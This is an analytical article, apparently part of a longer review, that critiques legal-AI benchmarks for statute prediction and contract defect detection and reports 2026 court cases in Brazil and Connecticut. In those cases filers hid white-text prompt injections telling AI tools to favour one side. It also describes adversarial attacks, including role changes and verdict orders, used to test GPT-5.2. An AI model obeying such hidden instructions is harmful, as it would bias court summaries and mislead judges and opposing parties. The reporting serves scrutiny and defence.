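The "statute correctness" column may also be mislabeled. The appendix defines it as an exact match with the updated list of statutes after a material change. Yet for all four systems tested, the overall score is within 0.001 of a weighted average of the alignment score (62%) and the statute correctness score (38%). This would be expected if the column instead showed the average score for edits that left the applicable statutes unchanged. If so, GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower on those edits (0.69) than on material ones (0.74), and its main weakness was not a failure to update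 its answers after material changes.

This test uses 8,000 pairs of cases built from templates. The cases average only 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 in LeCaRDv2, a collection of real judgments. One pair can combine several edits. In a bribery example, the edits add an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender, and the surrender makes Article 67 applicable. In the "expression" category, which should be harmless rewording, 42% of edits came with a change in the correct statutes. The scores for separate categories are therefore hard to interpret.

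### GPT-5.2 under attack

To test attacks that should not change the model's answer, Chen and colleagues added one of four kinds of text to a case: an invented legal authority, an order to reach a certain verdict, an attempt to give the model a new role, or text imitating the required output. They compared LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 given a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt or worked examples.

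| Measure | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | Worked examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Right both before and after | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.157 |
| Invariance | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| F1 under attack | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The attack success rate counts only cases that the system got right before the attack. For GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt, the unrounded rate is 0.5625, and the share of cases it got right both before and after the attack is 0.0082. If both figures cover the same pairs, the model was right before the attack in only 1.9% of them (0.0082 ÷ (1 − 0.5625)). The same calculation gives 31% for LexGuard.

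A rate of 0.5625 equals 9/16, so it may be based on as few as 16 cases. With 16 cases, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 77%, which includes LexGuard's 50%. LexGuard's clearest advantage in this test is its much higher initial accuracy.

GPT-5.2's accuracy before the attack looks so low because an answer apparently counted as right only if it listed every applicable statute and no others. Courts applied an average of 4.5 statutes per case in LeCaRDv2. These include general provisions, which cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending, and specific provisions, which define crimes. In an ordinary accuracy test on the same collection, the courts had applied only 23% of the general provisions that GPT-5.2 listed, compared with 71% of the specific ones.

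Invariance also looks low because the whole list of articles has to match. Suppose a model lists Articles 64, 65, 67 and 347 in a drug case, which cover confiscation, repeat offending, surrender and drug trafficking. If it drops Article 64 after an attack, the case counts as changed, even though the charge and the other three articles are the same. If a model has a 90% chance of keeping each of five articles, independently of the others, it keeps the whole list only 59% of the time. Under the same assumption, and if the model added no new articles, an invariance of 0.06 would correspond to keeping each of five articles about 56% of the time.

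So GPT-5.2 did not necessarily change the charge in 94% of cases. F1 is more informative because it gives credit for a partly correct list. But the comparison does not include F1 for the same cases before the attack, so it does not show how much the added text lowered the score. It also does not separate the effect of an attack from ordinary variation between runs.

LexGuard's overall F1 score is 0.56, but its scores range from 0.29 to 0.35 in a more detailed breakdown covering the four attacks on two collections of real judgments. An average cannot be higher than all its parts, so either the overall score includes other cases or one of the two sets of results is wrong. The attack success rates in the breakdown are also uncertain, because each is based on only two to four cases that LexGuard got right before the attack.

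The step-by-step prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to identify the legal question, match facts to each element of the candidate statutes, exclude similar statutes, and separate the facts of the case from instructions in the text. The prompt raised F1 by only 0.02 and slightly lowered invariance. Worked examples raised F1 by 0.05.

In a separate test on similar statutes, the model with the plain prompt selected exactly the right ones in 58.6% of cases where at least one applied. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 55.8%, and examples raised it to 62.5%. LexGuard reached 88.7%, though it failed all four smuggling cases and all four safety-accident cases. These results suggest that prompting alone does little to solve the problem, at least for GPT-5.2.

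### LexGuard and the stolen phone

LexGuard uses language models to read the case and a separate program to check whether a statute's conditions are met. Li's case would pass through it as follows:

1. **Statutes become conditions.** Before any case arrives, language models translate each article into logical rules. Theft requires, among other things, that someone took property out of another person's possession without consent. Fraud requires that the victim gave up the property because of a deception. Each rule has the form "if the article's conditions and the clause's conditions are true, this range of penalties applies". The team checks the rules for errors and contradictions and tests them on known cases.
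2. **Two agents read the case.** One model acts for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts, links them to passages in the text and proposes statutes. The prosecution agent might propose both theft and fraud, because Li pretended to be a customer. The defence agent might point out that the assistant only let Li look at the phone.
3. **The system matches facts to conditions.** It might record "taken without consent" as true and "given up because of a deception" as false.
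4. **A solver tests each statute.** Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, finds that the conditions for theft hold and those for fraud do not. It discards fraud.
5. **Conflicts go back to the agents.** If one agent says that the assistant gave Li the phone to keep and the other says that it was only to look at, the solver identifies the statements that clash. The system then returns to the text to correct them.
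6. **A model writes the judgment.** It may use only the statutes and penalties that survived the check.

Adding the forged payment makes the condition for fraud true, which changes the charge. The sentence "a judge believes this is fraud" matches no condition, so adding it should have no effect on the solver. But the agents also read that sentence, and it may influence which facts they extract.

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, which allowed up to three rounds of correction before human lawyers could take over. In the paper's example, a real case in which a man sold two grams of methamphetamine, the system proposed two years in prison, while the court had imposed one year and two months.

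The 2026 paper works through the same case in more detail, and the output contains errors the solver could not catch. According to the case text, police arrested the man and he then confessed. Both agents reported that he had surrendered voluntarily, so the solver accepted surrender as a ground for leniency. The text also mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no earlier prison sentence. The system still recorded one and treated the man as a repeat offender, which calls for a heavier sentence.

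Because the two agents agreed on the false surrender, there was no conflict to send back for correction. The solver can show that a conclusion follows from the extracted facts, but it cannot independently check those facts against the file. The system's instructions increase this risk by telling the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing. As printed, the defence agent's instructions for choosing statutes also tell it to support the prosecution, which would defeat the purpose of having two sides.

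The solver seems to improve the results. On specific provisions in LeCaRDv2, the full system had an F1 of 79.0%. Without the solver, the agents had an F1 of 61.0%, lower than the 69.9% for GPT-5.2 alone.

On average, a case takes about ten model calls and 107 seconds and costs about 8 US cents, so 10,000 cases would cost about $820. A firm could afford that for many tasks, but writing the rules is a larger obstacle. A weight threshold for drugs is easy to translate into logic, but a term such as "reasonable notice" or "serious circumstances" leaves the decision to a judge. Someone still has to make that decision before the solver can use it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard cannot fully represent deliberately vague rules and does not yet cover case law.

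### Do models learn the law or the test?

The 2025 version of the paper had much weaker evidence for LexGuard on material changes. Chen and colleagues inserted facts that made additional statutes apply, then measured the share of those statutes that each system found. Their system found 56.25%, and DeepSeek V3 alone found 55.93%. This measure doesn't penalize listing too many statutes, so a model that listed the whole criminal code would score 100%.

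A newer test uses pairs of cases, which makes that strategy fail. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) contains 11,478 pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish a charge, and the other case is nearly identical but differs in a single decisive condition, so the charge doesn't hold. The condition may concern the conduct itself, a justification such as self-defence, or the defendant's culpability. Language models helped write the altered cases, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample.

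Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, often kept the guilty verdict after the decisive condition had changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs seemed to solve the problem. On new pairs of the same kind, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 98.9% on a version of F1 that gives both verdicts equal weight.

The team then tried cases from two other collections, removing the evidence that supported the charge and in some versions leaving only the accusation. Fine-tuning had made Qwen3-8B worse at these:

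| Version of Qwen3-8B | Wrongly found the charge established, first collection | Wrongly found the charge established, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 63.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Edited with PROSE | 45.7% | 49.5% |

The fine-tuned model probably learned to recognise how the altered cases were written instead of which facts a charge requires. A high score on label-changing edits can therefore be misleading when training and test cases come from the same process.

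PROSE, the team's own method, makes a small change to the model's weights, meant to correct false guilty verdicts without disturbing correct ones. The edited model got both cases right in 76% of the pairs where the original Qwen3-8B had found the defendant guilty both times. However, 8.5% of the guilty verdicts that had been right became wrong. Making the model more reluctant to convict, until it corrected as many false verdicts, would have made 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts wrong. On the two outside collections, the edited model still wrongly found the charge established in almost half the cases that lacked sufficient evidence, and it rejected about 14% of the charges that the evidence supported.

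## Contracts altered to contain legal defects

A contract reviewer usually has only the final document and must notice a wrong clause without knowing how it read before. This is harder than updating a criminal charge after the facts change, because nobody tells the reviewer that anything has changed. *Better Call CLAUSE*, a benchmark released in November 2025 by Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues at Arizona State University, tested four models on 7,514 altered contract files. The model with the best detection score labelled nearly every contract defective, including the unaltered ones.

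### Making the altered contracts

The original contracts come from two public collections, CUAD and ContractNLI. CUAD's 510 contracts were also used in the line-break test. *CUAD* (2021) reports that they cover 25 types, run from a few pages to over a hundred, and contain 13,101 clauses that experts labelled as worth a lawyer's attention. ContractNLI has about 607 contracts, mostly non-disclosure agreements, each paired with short statements. A model has to decide whether the contract supports each statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. One example statement, from *CEBench* (2024), is that the party receiving confidential information may independently develop something similar.

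The 7,514 files are therefore versions of about 1,100 contracts. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the defects. The sample prompts contained a role, such as senior compliance officer, a definition and examples of the defect, and an instruction to make five or six changes per contract. The model recorded the old text, the new text and an explanation for each change. For changes meant to break a law, it also had to cite the law and link to two sources for that law. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each change with the clause or law it was supposed to conflict with and rejected weak ones. The final set has 23,955 changes, about three per file.

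Each of the five kinds of defect comes in two forms. In one, the contract conflicts with itself (3,776 files), and in the other it conflicts with outside law (3,738 files). These examples and definitions come from the team's prompts and checking guidelines:

| Defect | Conflict inside the contract | Conflict with outside law |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Client" means any buyer in one section and only long-term customers in another | A duty to provide meal breaks becomes encouragement to take them |
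| Inconsistency | Invoices are due in 45 days, but late fees start after 30 | A landlord may take 60 days to return a deposit where the law allows 30 |
| Misaligned terminology | "Net Revenue" excludes expenses in the definition but includes them in the royalty clause | A term departs from its meaning in a statute |
| Omission | A section loses words that another section relies on | The contract drops a consumer protection the law requires |
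| Structural flaw | A clause appears in two places with conflicting effects | A required disclosure sits in an unrelated section |

### An omission and a structural flaw

One published omission is in an agreement under which the drug company Valeant promotes a product for another company, Dova. Section 1.19 defined a "Detail" as a face-to-face sales call with an oral presentation of the product, and excluded presentations at conventions and speaker meetings. The altered version drops "face-to-face" and "orally". It also drops "Neither e-details, nor", so a convention presentation now counts as a Detail. According to the answer key, the agreement uses Details to calculate promotion fees, so the change could affect how much Valeant earns.

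The answer key lists the wider definition as a conflict with section 4.2.2, which requires Valeant to record every Detail and report the total each quarter. But that section still works with the wider definition, since Valeant would record more Details. Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect the change during filtering because it had the original text. A model that reads only the altered contract doesn't have the original definition, and could reasonably find no conflict between the two sections.

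Another of the team's examples narrows the definition of "Content" to text and images, but a later section still grants the right to perform that content publicly and digitally. That right makes little sense for text and images, so this defect is easier to detect, and a careful reader could find it without seeing the original contract.

Suppose someone creates a structural flaw in the lease from the first section by moving the rule that bars tenants who owe rent from terminating. They move it from clause 22 to a schedule about insurance and put a rule about postal addresses in its place. Clause 14.2, on termination, still refers to clause 22, so a tenant in arrears could argue that the bar no longer limits the right to terminate. To find the flaw, a model has to follow the cross-reference and notice that the rule about addresses doesn't fit.

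The real cases that Choudhury and colleagues cite are less convincing as models for the test. For structural flaws, they cite *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute*, but the US Supreme Court enforced the disputed clause. For omissions, they cite *Perini v. Greate Bay*, in which a construction firm faced a $14.5 million liability, over twenty times its fee, because its contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as missed profits). The law does not require such a waiver, and leaving it out need not contradict any other clause. Removing one would therefore probably not count as a defect under CLAUSE's rules, even though clients most need reviewers to catch this kind of omission.

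### Is there a defect?

In the first task, each model read altered and unaltered contracts and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each one contained any discrepancy. The two main measures were recall, the share of altered contracts that the model flagged, and precision, the share of flagged contracts that were altered. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

On CUAD contracts with planted legal ambiguities, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 91.8%, a precision of 48.7% and an accuracy of 48.1%. The false-alarm rate follows from these figures:

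1. For every 100 altered contracts, the model flagged about 92.
2. These 92 made up 48.7% of everything it flagged, so it also flagged about 97 unaltered contracts.
3. The accuracy figure fits only if there were about 102 unaltered contracts for every 100 altered ones.
4. The model therefore flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts (97 ÷ 102).

The same calculation for the other models gives:

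| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 73% | 51% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 82% | 33% | 41% |

Flagging every contract would give an F1 of about 66%, higher than any of the four models scored, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's high recall is not evidence of skill. If a contract had counted as correct only when the model flagged the altered version and cleared the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash could have scored at most 5%.

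If a firm had 1,000 contracts, 50 of them defective, a model with these rates would flag 46 of the defective contracts and about 900 of the sound ones. Lawyers would have to read almost all the contracts. Four of the 54 contracts the model cleared would be defective, or about 7%, compared with about 5% of the flagged ones.

Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. Real contracts contain mistakes, and the prompt did not define "discrepancy" or set a minimum severity. In one US lawsuit that Choudhury and colleagues cite, the contract gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach.

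GPT-4o mini and Llama flagged the unaltered contracts more often than the altered ones. Existing mistakes do not explain this, because an altered contract should keep nearly all of the original's mistakes and have new ones as well. The gap is even larger on ContractNLI, where Llama flagged 70% of the unaltered contracts and about 19% of those with planted legal ambiguities. The two sets of files may differ in length or formatting, or some failed requests may have counted as "no". Until someone finds the cause, these scores are poor evidence of how well the models detect defects.

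Choudhury and colleagues also conclude that ContractNLI is harder than CUAD, based partly on its lower F1 scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, most of the drop in F1 comes from ContractNLI's higher share of unaltered contracts. ContractNLI has about two unaltered contracts for every altered one in this test, so a model that flags nearly everything has a precision of about 33%, compared with 49% on CUAD.

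### Type, location and reason

The second task used only altered contracts, and the model had to say whether each contract conflicted with itself or with outside law. The team describes three possible answers, including "no contradiction", but the printed prompt allows only two, so a guess would be right about half the time. On CUAD, average accuracy across the five kinds of defect was 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama, 53% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55% for GPT-4o mini. On ContractNLI, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 67% and GPT-4o mini 63%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 50%.

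GPT-4o mini's best result on CUAD was 63.9%, for structural flaws. But 57% of the structural-flaw files in the whole benchmark have internal conflicts, so always choosing "internal conflict" might have done almost as well.

In the third task, the models had to quote every defective passage, explain the problem and, if the passage conflicted with outside law, cite that law. A quotation counted as a match if it shared a sentence with a planted defect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the explanations from 0 to 5. The table shows averages for CUAD when the prompt had no worked example, and gives the two judges' scores as a range.

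| Model | Planted defects missed | Quoted passages that matched no planted defect | Clarity | Completeness | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 80% | 4.0–4.3 | 1.9–2.5 | 3.0–3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% | 4.0–4.4 | 1.8–2.5 | 2.9–3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 82% | 3.5–4.1 | 1.4–1.8 | 2.2–2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 80% | 3.7–4.0 | 1.4–2.0 | 2.3–2.6 |

On average, every model missed more than half of the planted defects. Models also quoted passages that matched no planted defect, but these cannot all be counted as errors because nobody listed the defects already in the original contracts.

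Choudhury and colleagues report that adding a worked example to the prompt reduced missed defects and increased unmatched quotations. Their detailed figures show the opposite for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on CUAD, so either the description or the column labels may be wrong. Even if the labels are swapped, every model missed more than half of the defects.

The paper also reports much higher scores for locating defects. Gemini 2.0 Flash's quotations had a word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) of 72.8% on CUAD. This average probably covers only the defects the model found, because counting missed defects as zero would have kept it below about 43%. The score therefore seems to measure how accurately the model quoted a passage after finding it.

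The explanations were clear but incomplete. A lawyer who skims them could easily overestimate the quality of the analysis, because a paragraph can read well even if it omits the main legal risk.

Legal citations were the weakest part of the output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, named the same law as the answer key for 12% to 14% of defects on CUAD and 7% to 12% on ContractNLI, depending on the judge and the prompt. Some of the expected citations are doubtful. In one example, "agree to act in good faith" becomes "agree to attempt to act in good faith", and the key cites California Commercial Code § 1304. That section imposes a duty of good faith whatever the contract's wording, so it is unclear whether the new wording violates it. In its guidelines for human reviewers, the team treats softening a promise to comply with the law into one to make "reasonable efforts" as too weak a change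 to count.

A wrong reference to a statute can be easy to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of financial documents, includes a contract that cites government investment regulations for the definition of "basic medical insurance", when the correct source is the Social Insurance Law.

### How reliable is the answer key?

CLAUSE contains few subtle errors by design, although Choudhury and colleagues conclude from it that models often miss subtle errors. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter and instructed it to reject any internal conflicts that were "weak, subtle, open to interpretation" or needed legal expertise to identify. If the filter worked, the models missed fairly obvious conflicts, but the promotion agreement suggests that it did not, in which case some of the answers counted as misses were reasonable.

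The same two Gemini models also had several roles in the benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the defects and then scored highest at locating them, ahead of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. This may be because the defects were the kinds of edits it tends to make. Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered the defects, was tested on them and helped to judge the explanations, including its own.

Human checking was extensive, but lawyers did little of it. One legal expert confirmed that the categories of defect were realistic, and three specialists in language processing checked 13,275 changes and accepted 98.58% of them. Choudhury and colleagues say the checked changes make up 25% of the dataset, but their table lists 23,955 changes in total, which would make the share 55%. The 25% might refer to the dataset before filtering, which would then have had 53,100 changes. In that case, the filter would have removed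 more than half of them, even though the reviewers accepted nearly all the changes they checked.

Agreement among the three reviewers was also surprisingly high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Because so many answers were "yes", this means any two reviewers disagreed on only about 4 to 11 of the 13,275 changes. The reviewers could see the model's explanation of each defect while deciding, which may have led them to the same answers.

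Other benchmarks built on CUAD have faulty answer keys too. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) describes a review of nine disputed answers to questions about CUAD contracts. For six of them, the key was invalid or the contract did not contain enough information to support it. According to one key, a party had no rights to user guides and manuals, although the contract expressly granted rights to documentation. The review covered only disputed answers, so the share of faulty keys in the full set is probably much lower.

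### Newer tests with planted errors

All four models in CLAUSE are now old. The closest newer test is *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026), which covers the final check of a contract for misused defined terms, wrong cross-references and inconsistent language. Experienced lawyers prepared its contracts by hand, so it does not rely on model-written defects as CLAUSE does. In the August 2026 version, only one model reached an average recall of 0.75 across the types of error. In the abstract on the conference page, only one model exceeds 0.60. Newer models or a change in the test may explain the difference.

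Bang and colleagues point out that leading models do well on general benchmarks that seem to test related skills, such as checking long texts for consistency. A good score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model can proofread a contract.

Training a model to find planted errors may not help it with other parts of contract review. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) inserted 26 types of one-sided term, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 sound clauses from Japanese government model contracts. Training a model to spot these terms did not improve its coverage of review points from official commentary on other contracts. The commentary emphasised consequences for start-ups, such as the effect on a later sale of the company. On contracts held back from training, the paper's model covered 24% of the review points, compared with 17% for LLM-jp-4.1 33B.

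False alarms also occur when a contract says nothing about a point. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the review system Jev-1.13.0 was right on 92% of the questions where the contract contradicted a statement, but only 60% of those where the contract did not mention it. The 92% figure comes from just 13 contracts. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of 19 models on CUAD, counts how often models make the opposite error of answering that there is no related clause when there is one.

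The design of the review software can matter as much as the model. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 conflicts between distant sections of four long documents. In a software licence, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore and another sent disputes over termination to a court in Tokyo. Ten models reviewed the documents in two ways: one agent read the whole document, or five agents each read part of it and the system combined their reports.

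Every model that could find such conflicts when it read the whole document found at least two-thirds fewer when the document was split among agents. Fukui later discovered that the agents' section labels had not matched the documents, and repeated the test on two of them with correct labels. Claude Opus 4.7 found 87.5% of the conflicts when it read the whole document and 15% when five agents shared it. A better model would not solve the problem, because there may be no agent that sees both conflicting clauses.

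Fukui also ran the five-agent system on versions of the contracts without the planted conflicts. Newer Claude models missed fewer conflicts than older ones but raised more false alarms on these clean documents. Models from other companies raised few or no false alarms, but most of them missed nearly all the conflicts. A buyer of contract-review software should therefore ask how often it misses conflicts, how often it raises false alarms, and whether any single agent reads the whole contract.

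*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) compared models with lawyers on ten real, anonymised procurement contracts, using a standard review checklist, and concluded that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy in identifying legal issues. The contracts had no planted defects, so the study does not show whether a lawyer or a model is more likely to notice an altered clause. A firm could test this by planting one conflict in each of ten old contracts, leaving ten others unchanged, and giving all twenty to both the model and a lawyer who does not know which contracts were altered.

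## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

In 2026, courts in Brazil and Connecticut punished people for prompt injection because their filings contained text written for any AI tool that might process the document. Unlike the altered clauses in the contract tests, this text was invisible to readers.

### How a tool reads what a judge can't see

When a clerk asks an AI tool to summarise a motion, the tool usually reads the PDF's text layer, so it can read white words on a white page as easily as the heading. The tool combines the motion's text with the court's standing instructions and the clerk's request, and the model receives all of it as one stream of text. If the motion contains instructions for how AI tools should summarise it, the model therefore receives them in the same form as the clerk's request.

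Software can mark where the motion begins and ends, and developers train models to treat the text between the marks as material to analyse, but this learned behaviour can fail. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models noticed hidden instructions and reported them, while others did not. A technical note by CIJMG (2026), a policy centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, therefore overstates the problem when it attributes the attack to the inability of language models to tell a system's instructions from the data a user supplies.

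The distinction is harder to draw in court filings than in most documents, because filings are full of requests. "The court should grant this motion" is ordinary advocacy, and a model has to report it as one side's position without adopting it. The other side can respond to visible advocacy but not to hidden text, and a judge who checks a slanted summary against the page will not find the reason for the slant. About a year before the Connecticut case, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that invisible instructions might bias a summary, distort a check on whether a filing meets the rules, or affect how a court sorts its cases.

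### The petition in Parauapebas

The Brazilian case began as an employment claim in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará. A worker asked the 3rd Labour Court to recognise an employment relationship and award severance, overtime and hazard pay. The claim was worth R$842,500.87, according to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar association. The defendant never replied, and the court upheld part of the claim.

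Brazil's labour courts use a generative AI tool called Galileu. It helps judges and their staff draft rulings (Marques, *Prompt injection*). One regional labour court developed it, and the Superior Council of Labour Justice then adopted it nationally (Lerer, *When Text Became a Weapon*). Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior was using Galileu to review a worker's petition when the tool flagged a passage in white type on a white background (JetStream Security, *AI Advisory*).

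The passage contained instructions for any AI tool working on the case to prepare a superficial defence and not to challenge the worker's documents. The more likely target was a tool used by the defendant's lawyers, since courts don't write defences, although news reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describe this as an attack on the court's AI.

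The judge ruled on 12 May 2026, or 13 May by some accounts. He found that the two lawyers who signed the petition had hidden the text on purpose, and that doing so offended the dignity of the judicial process. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) reports a joint penalty of 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (US$16,000). There seem to be no reports of an appeal.

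### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut Superior Court in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other things. Elliott asked for a default, which a court can enter against a party that fails to take a required step, and the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed another motion for default. It contained an instruction, repeated several times in white 3-point type, for any AI model to agree with the motion and help reverse the clerk's refusal.

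Judge Walter Spader Jr., rather than any software, found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). The invisible text still took up room, so two of Elliott's filings had larger gaps than the others. The judge ordered Elliott to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. Elliott hid more text in the next filing, and on the morning of the hearing filed two more documents, one with a hidden message and the other with a hidden link to a video. These later additions were jokes and contained no instructions for a model.

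At the hearing, Elliott described the first passage as an audit to find out whether anyone was reading the filings, since some of the court's orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED". The judge did not believe this. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an email to the news site 404 Media in which Elliott later defended the audit. Elliott argued that either the court had no AI tool and nobody would ever have discovered the text, or it had one and the audit would have revealed it. The first half is wrong, since the judge discovered the text without such a tool. The argument also leaves out the most important outcome, in which a tool follows the instruction and nobody notices.

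Connecticut had recently adopted a rule requiring people to verify what AI tools produce for court filings, to catch unreliable output such as invented cases. Elliott had tampered with the input instead, so the judge relied on the general duties of good faith and candour and on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings.

Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order of 6 August at length. The judge compared the hidden text to approaching the court without the other side's knowledge, and wrote that Elliott could have addressed AI tools "in plain, visible words that everyone could see and answer". The order also cites a Brazilian decision on prompt injection, which the judge translated with Google's Gemini.

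Elliott lost permission to file electronically and must now file on paper. The judge called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Printing removes hidden instructions because a printed page has no text layer and white type leaves no mark on it. Elliott can continue the case and may still use AI to prepare filings if a person checks them. Bush and Gray describe the order as apparently the first US decision to punish prompt injection aimed at a court. Berman does not mention an appeal.

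### Attempt, reading and effect

Headlines about these cases tend to merge three separate questions.

| Question | Parauapebas | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone attempt manipulation? | Yes, the judge found that the lawyers acted on purpose | Yes, the judge rejected the audit explanation |
| Did a court tool read the text? | Yes, Galileu flagged it | No, the court does not use AI to review filings |
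| Did the text change an output? | No sign that it did | No, it had no effect on a ruling |

Both judges could punish the attempt without answering the third question. Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The third question is the important one for understanding how well models resist hidden text, and the two cases provide very little evidence on it.

Galileu's warning shows that the tool detected one passage on one occasion. The passage could still have influenced the tool's summary. To rule this out, someone would have to compare several runs of the petition through Galileu with the hidden text against several without it. Repeated runs are needed because models often produce different results from the same input. No such comparison seems to have been published. The worker's partial success is not evidence of manipulation, because the defendant never contested the claim.

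The Connecticut finding covers only the court's own tools. The defendant's lawyers received the same filings, and the finding does not establish whether their software read the hidden text.

### Later cases in Brazil

More Brazilian cases followed within days. On 21 May 2026, the press reported that a civil court in São Paulo had ordered a lawyer to explain hidden instructions in a petition (Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, *Prompt injection em petições judiciais*, 2026).

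*Prompt injection no TJMG* (Ferraz, 2026) reports that two judges in Minas Gerais found hidden instructions the same month. In Ibirité, a lawyer had used the footers of an appeal to tell AI tools to favour the client in every summary. In Belo Horizonte, another had told the court's tool to grant requests without careful analysis. Both sets of instructions were clearly meant for a court's tools, unlike the Parauapebas text. The judges fined both lawyers and referred them to the bar association and the police.

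In June, the Rondônia branch of the bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for the same practice. Rondônia Dinâmica (2026) reports that the branch's president acted before the court's formal notice arrived and that the decision still needed the council's confirmation.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court detected its first case of hidden instructions in September. The client was a public servant in Minas Gerais who had lost her post in a dispute over racial quotas. Her lawyer's filing contained two identical hidden passages of more than 400 words, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. They set out arguments for her appeal and suggested the result. A filter that looks only for commands could miss text like this, because much of it reads like an ordinary legal brief. The text could still bias a summary by adding arguments for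 one side that the other side never sees.

The court's technology department alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin. The lawyer admitted hiding the text, said that the client had not known, and blamed distress at the lower courts' failure to examine the issue. When voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of R$3,242, about one twenty-sixth of the Parauapebas penalty. Zanin also referred the lawyer to the bar and to federal prosecutors. He denied using AI to analyse cases. The lawyer's admission confirms the attempt, but nothing suggests that it changed an AI system's output.

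Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 soon afterwards, according to Pontes's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026), published on 1 October. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters stormed the seats of Brazil's three branches of government. Moraes also notified the bar and ordered immediate compliance with an agreement between the defendant and prosecutors, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF* (2026). On 3 November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine at the same court over an instruction in small type, but it is unclear whether this was a new case.

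### Why the count is not a rate

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has searched the filings it receives for hidden text. By early June it had identified at least 11 affected cases from four states. By 11 November it had identified at least 40 affected filings, according to *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026).

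These figures do not show that the practice nearly quadrupled, because the first counts cases and the second counts filings, and one case can contain several affected filings. A court that searches harder will also find more hidden text, even if lawyers hide it no more often than before. Someone counting headlines could also mistake the Parauapebas case for a new one, because Tom's Hardware published its story on 1 November, almost six months after the ruling.

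Calculating how common hidden instructions are requires the number of filings searched and the share of hidden instructions that the search detects. The true number would be about 80 if the search at the Superior Court of Justice found half of them, and about 800 if it found one in twenty. Tavares (2026), in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*, quotes the view that the known cases are only the tip of the iceberg. This may be true, but the known cases alone are not enough to estimate how many went undetected.

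A random sample would give a better estimate. If a court checked 10,000 randomly chosen filings and found three with hidden instructions, the true rate would probably lie between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 1,100. This range would still cover only instructions hidden in ways that the check can detect.

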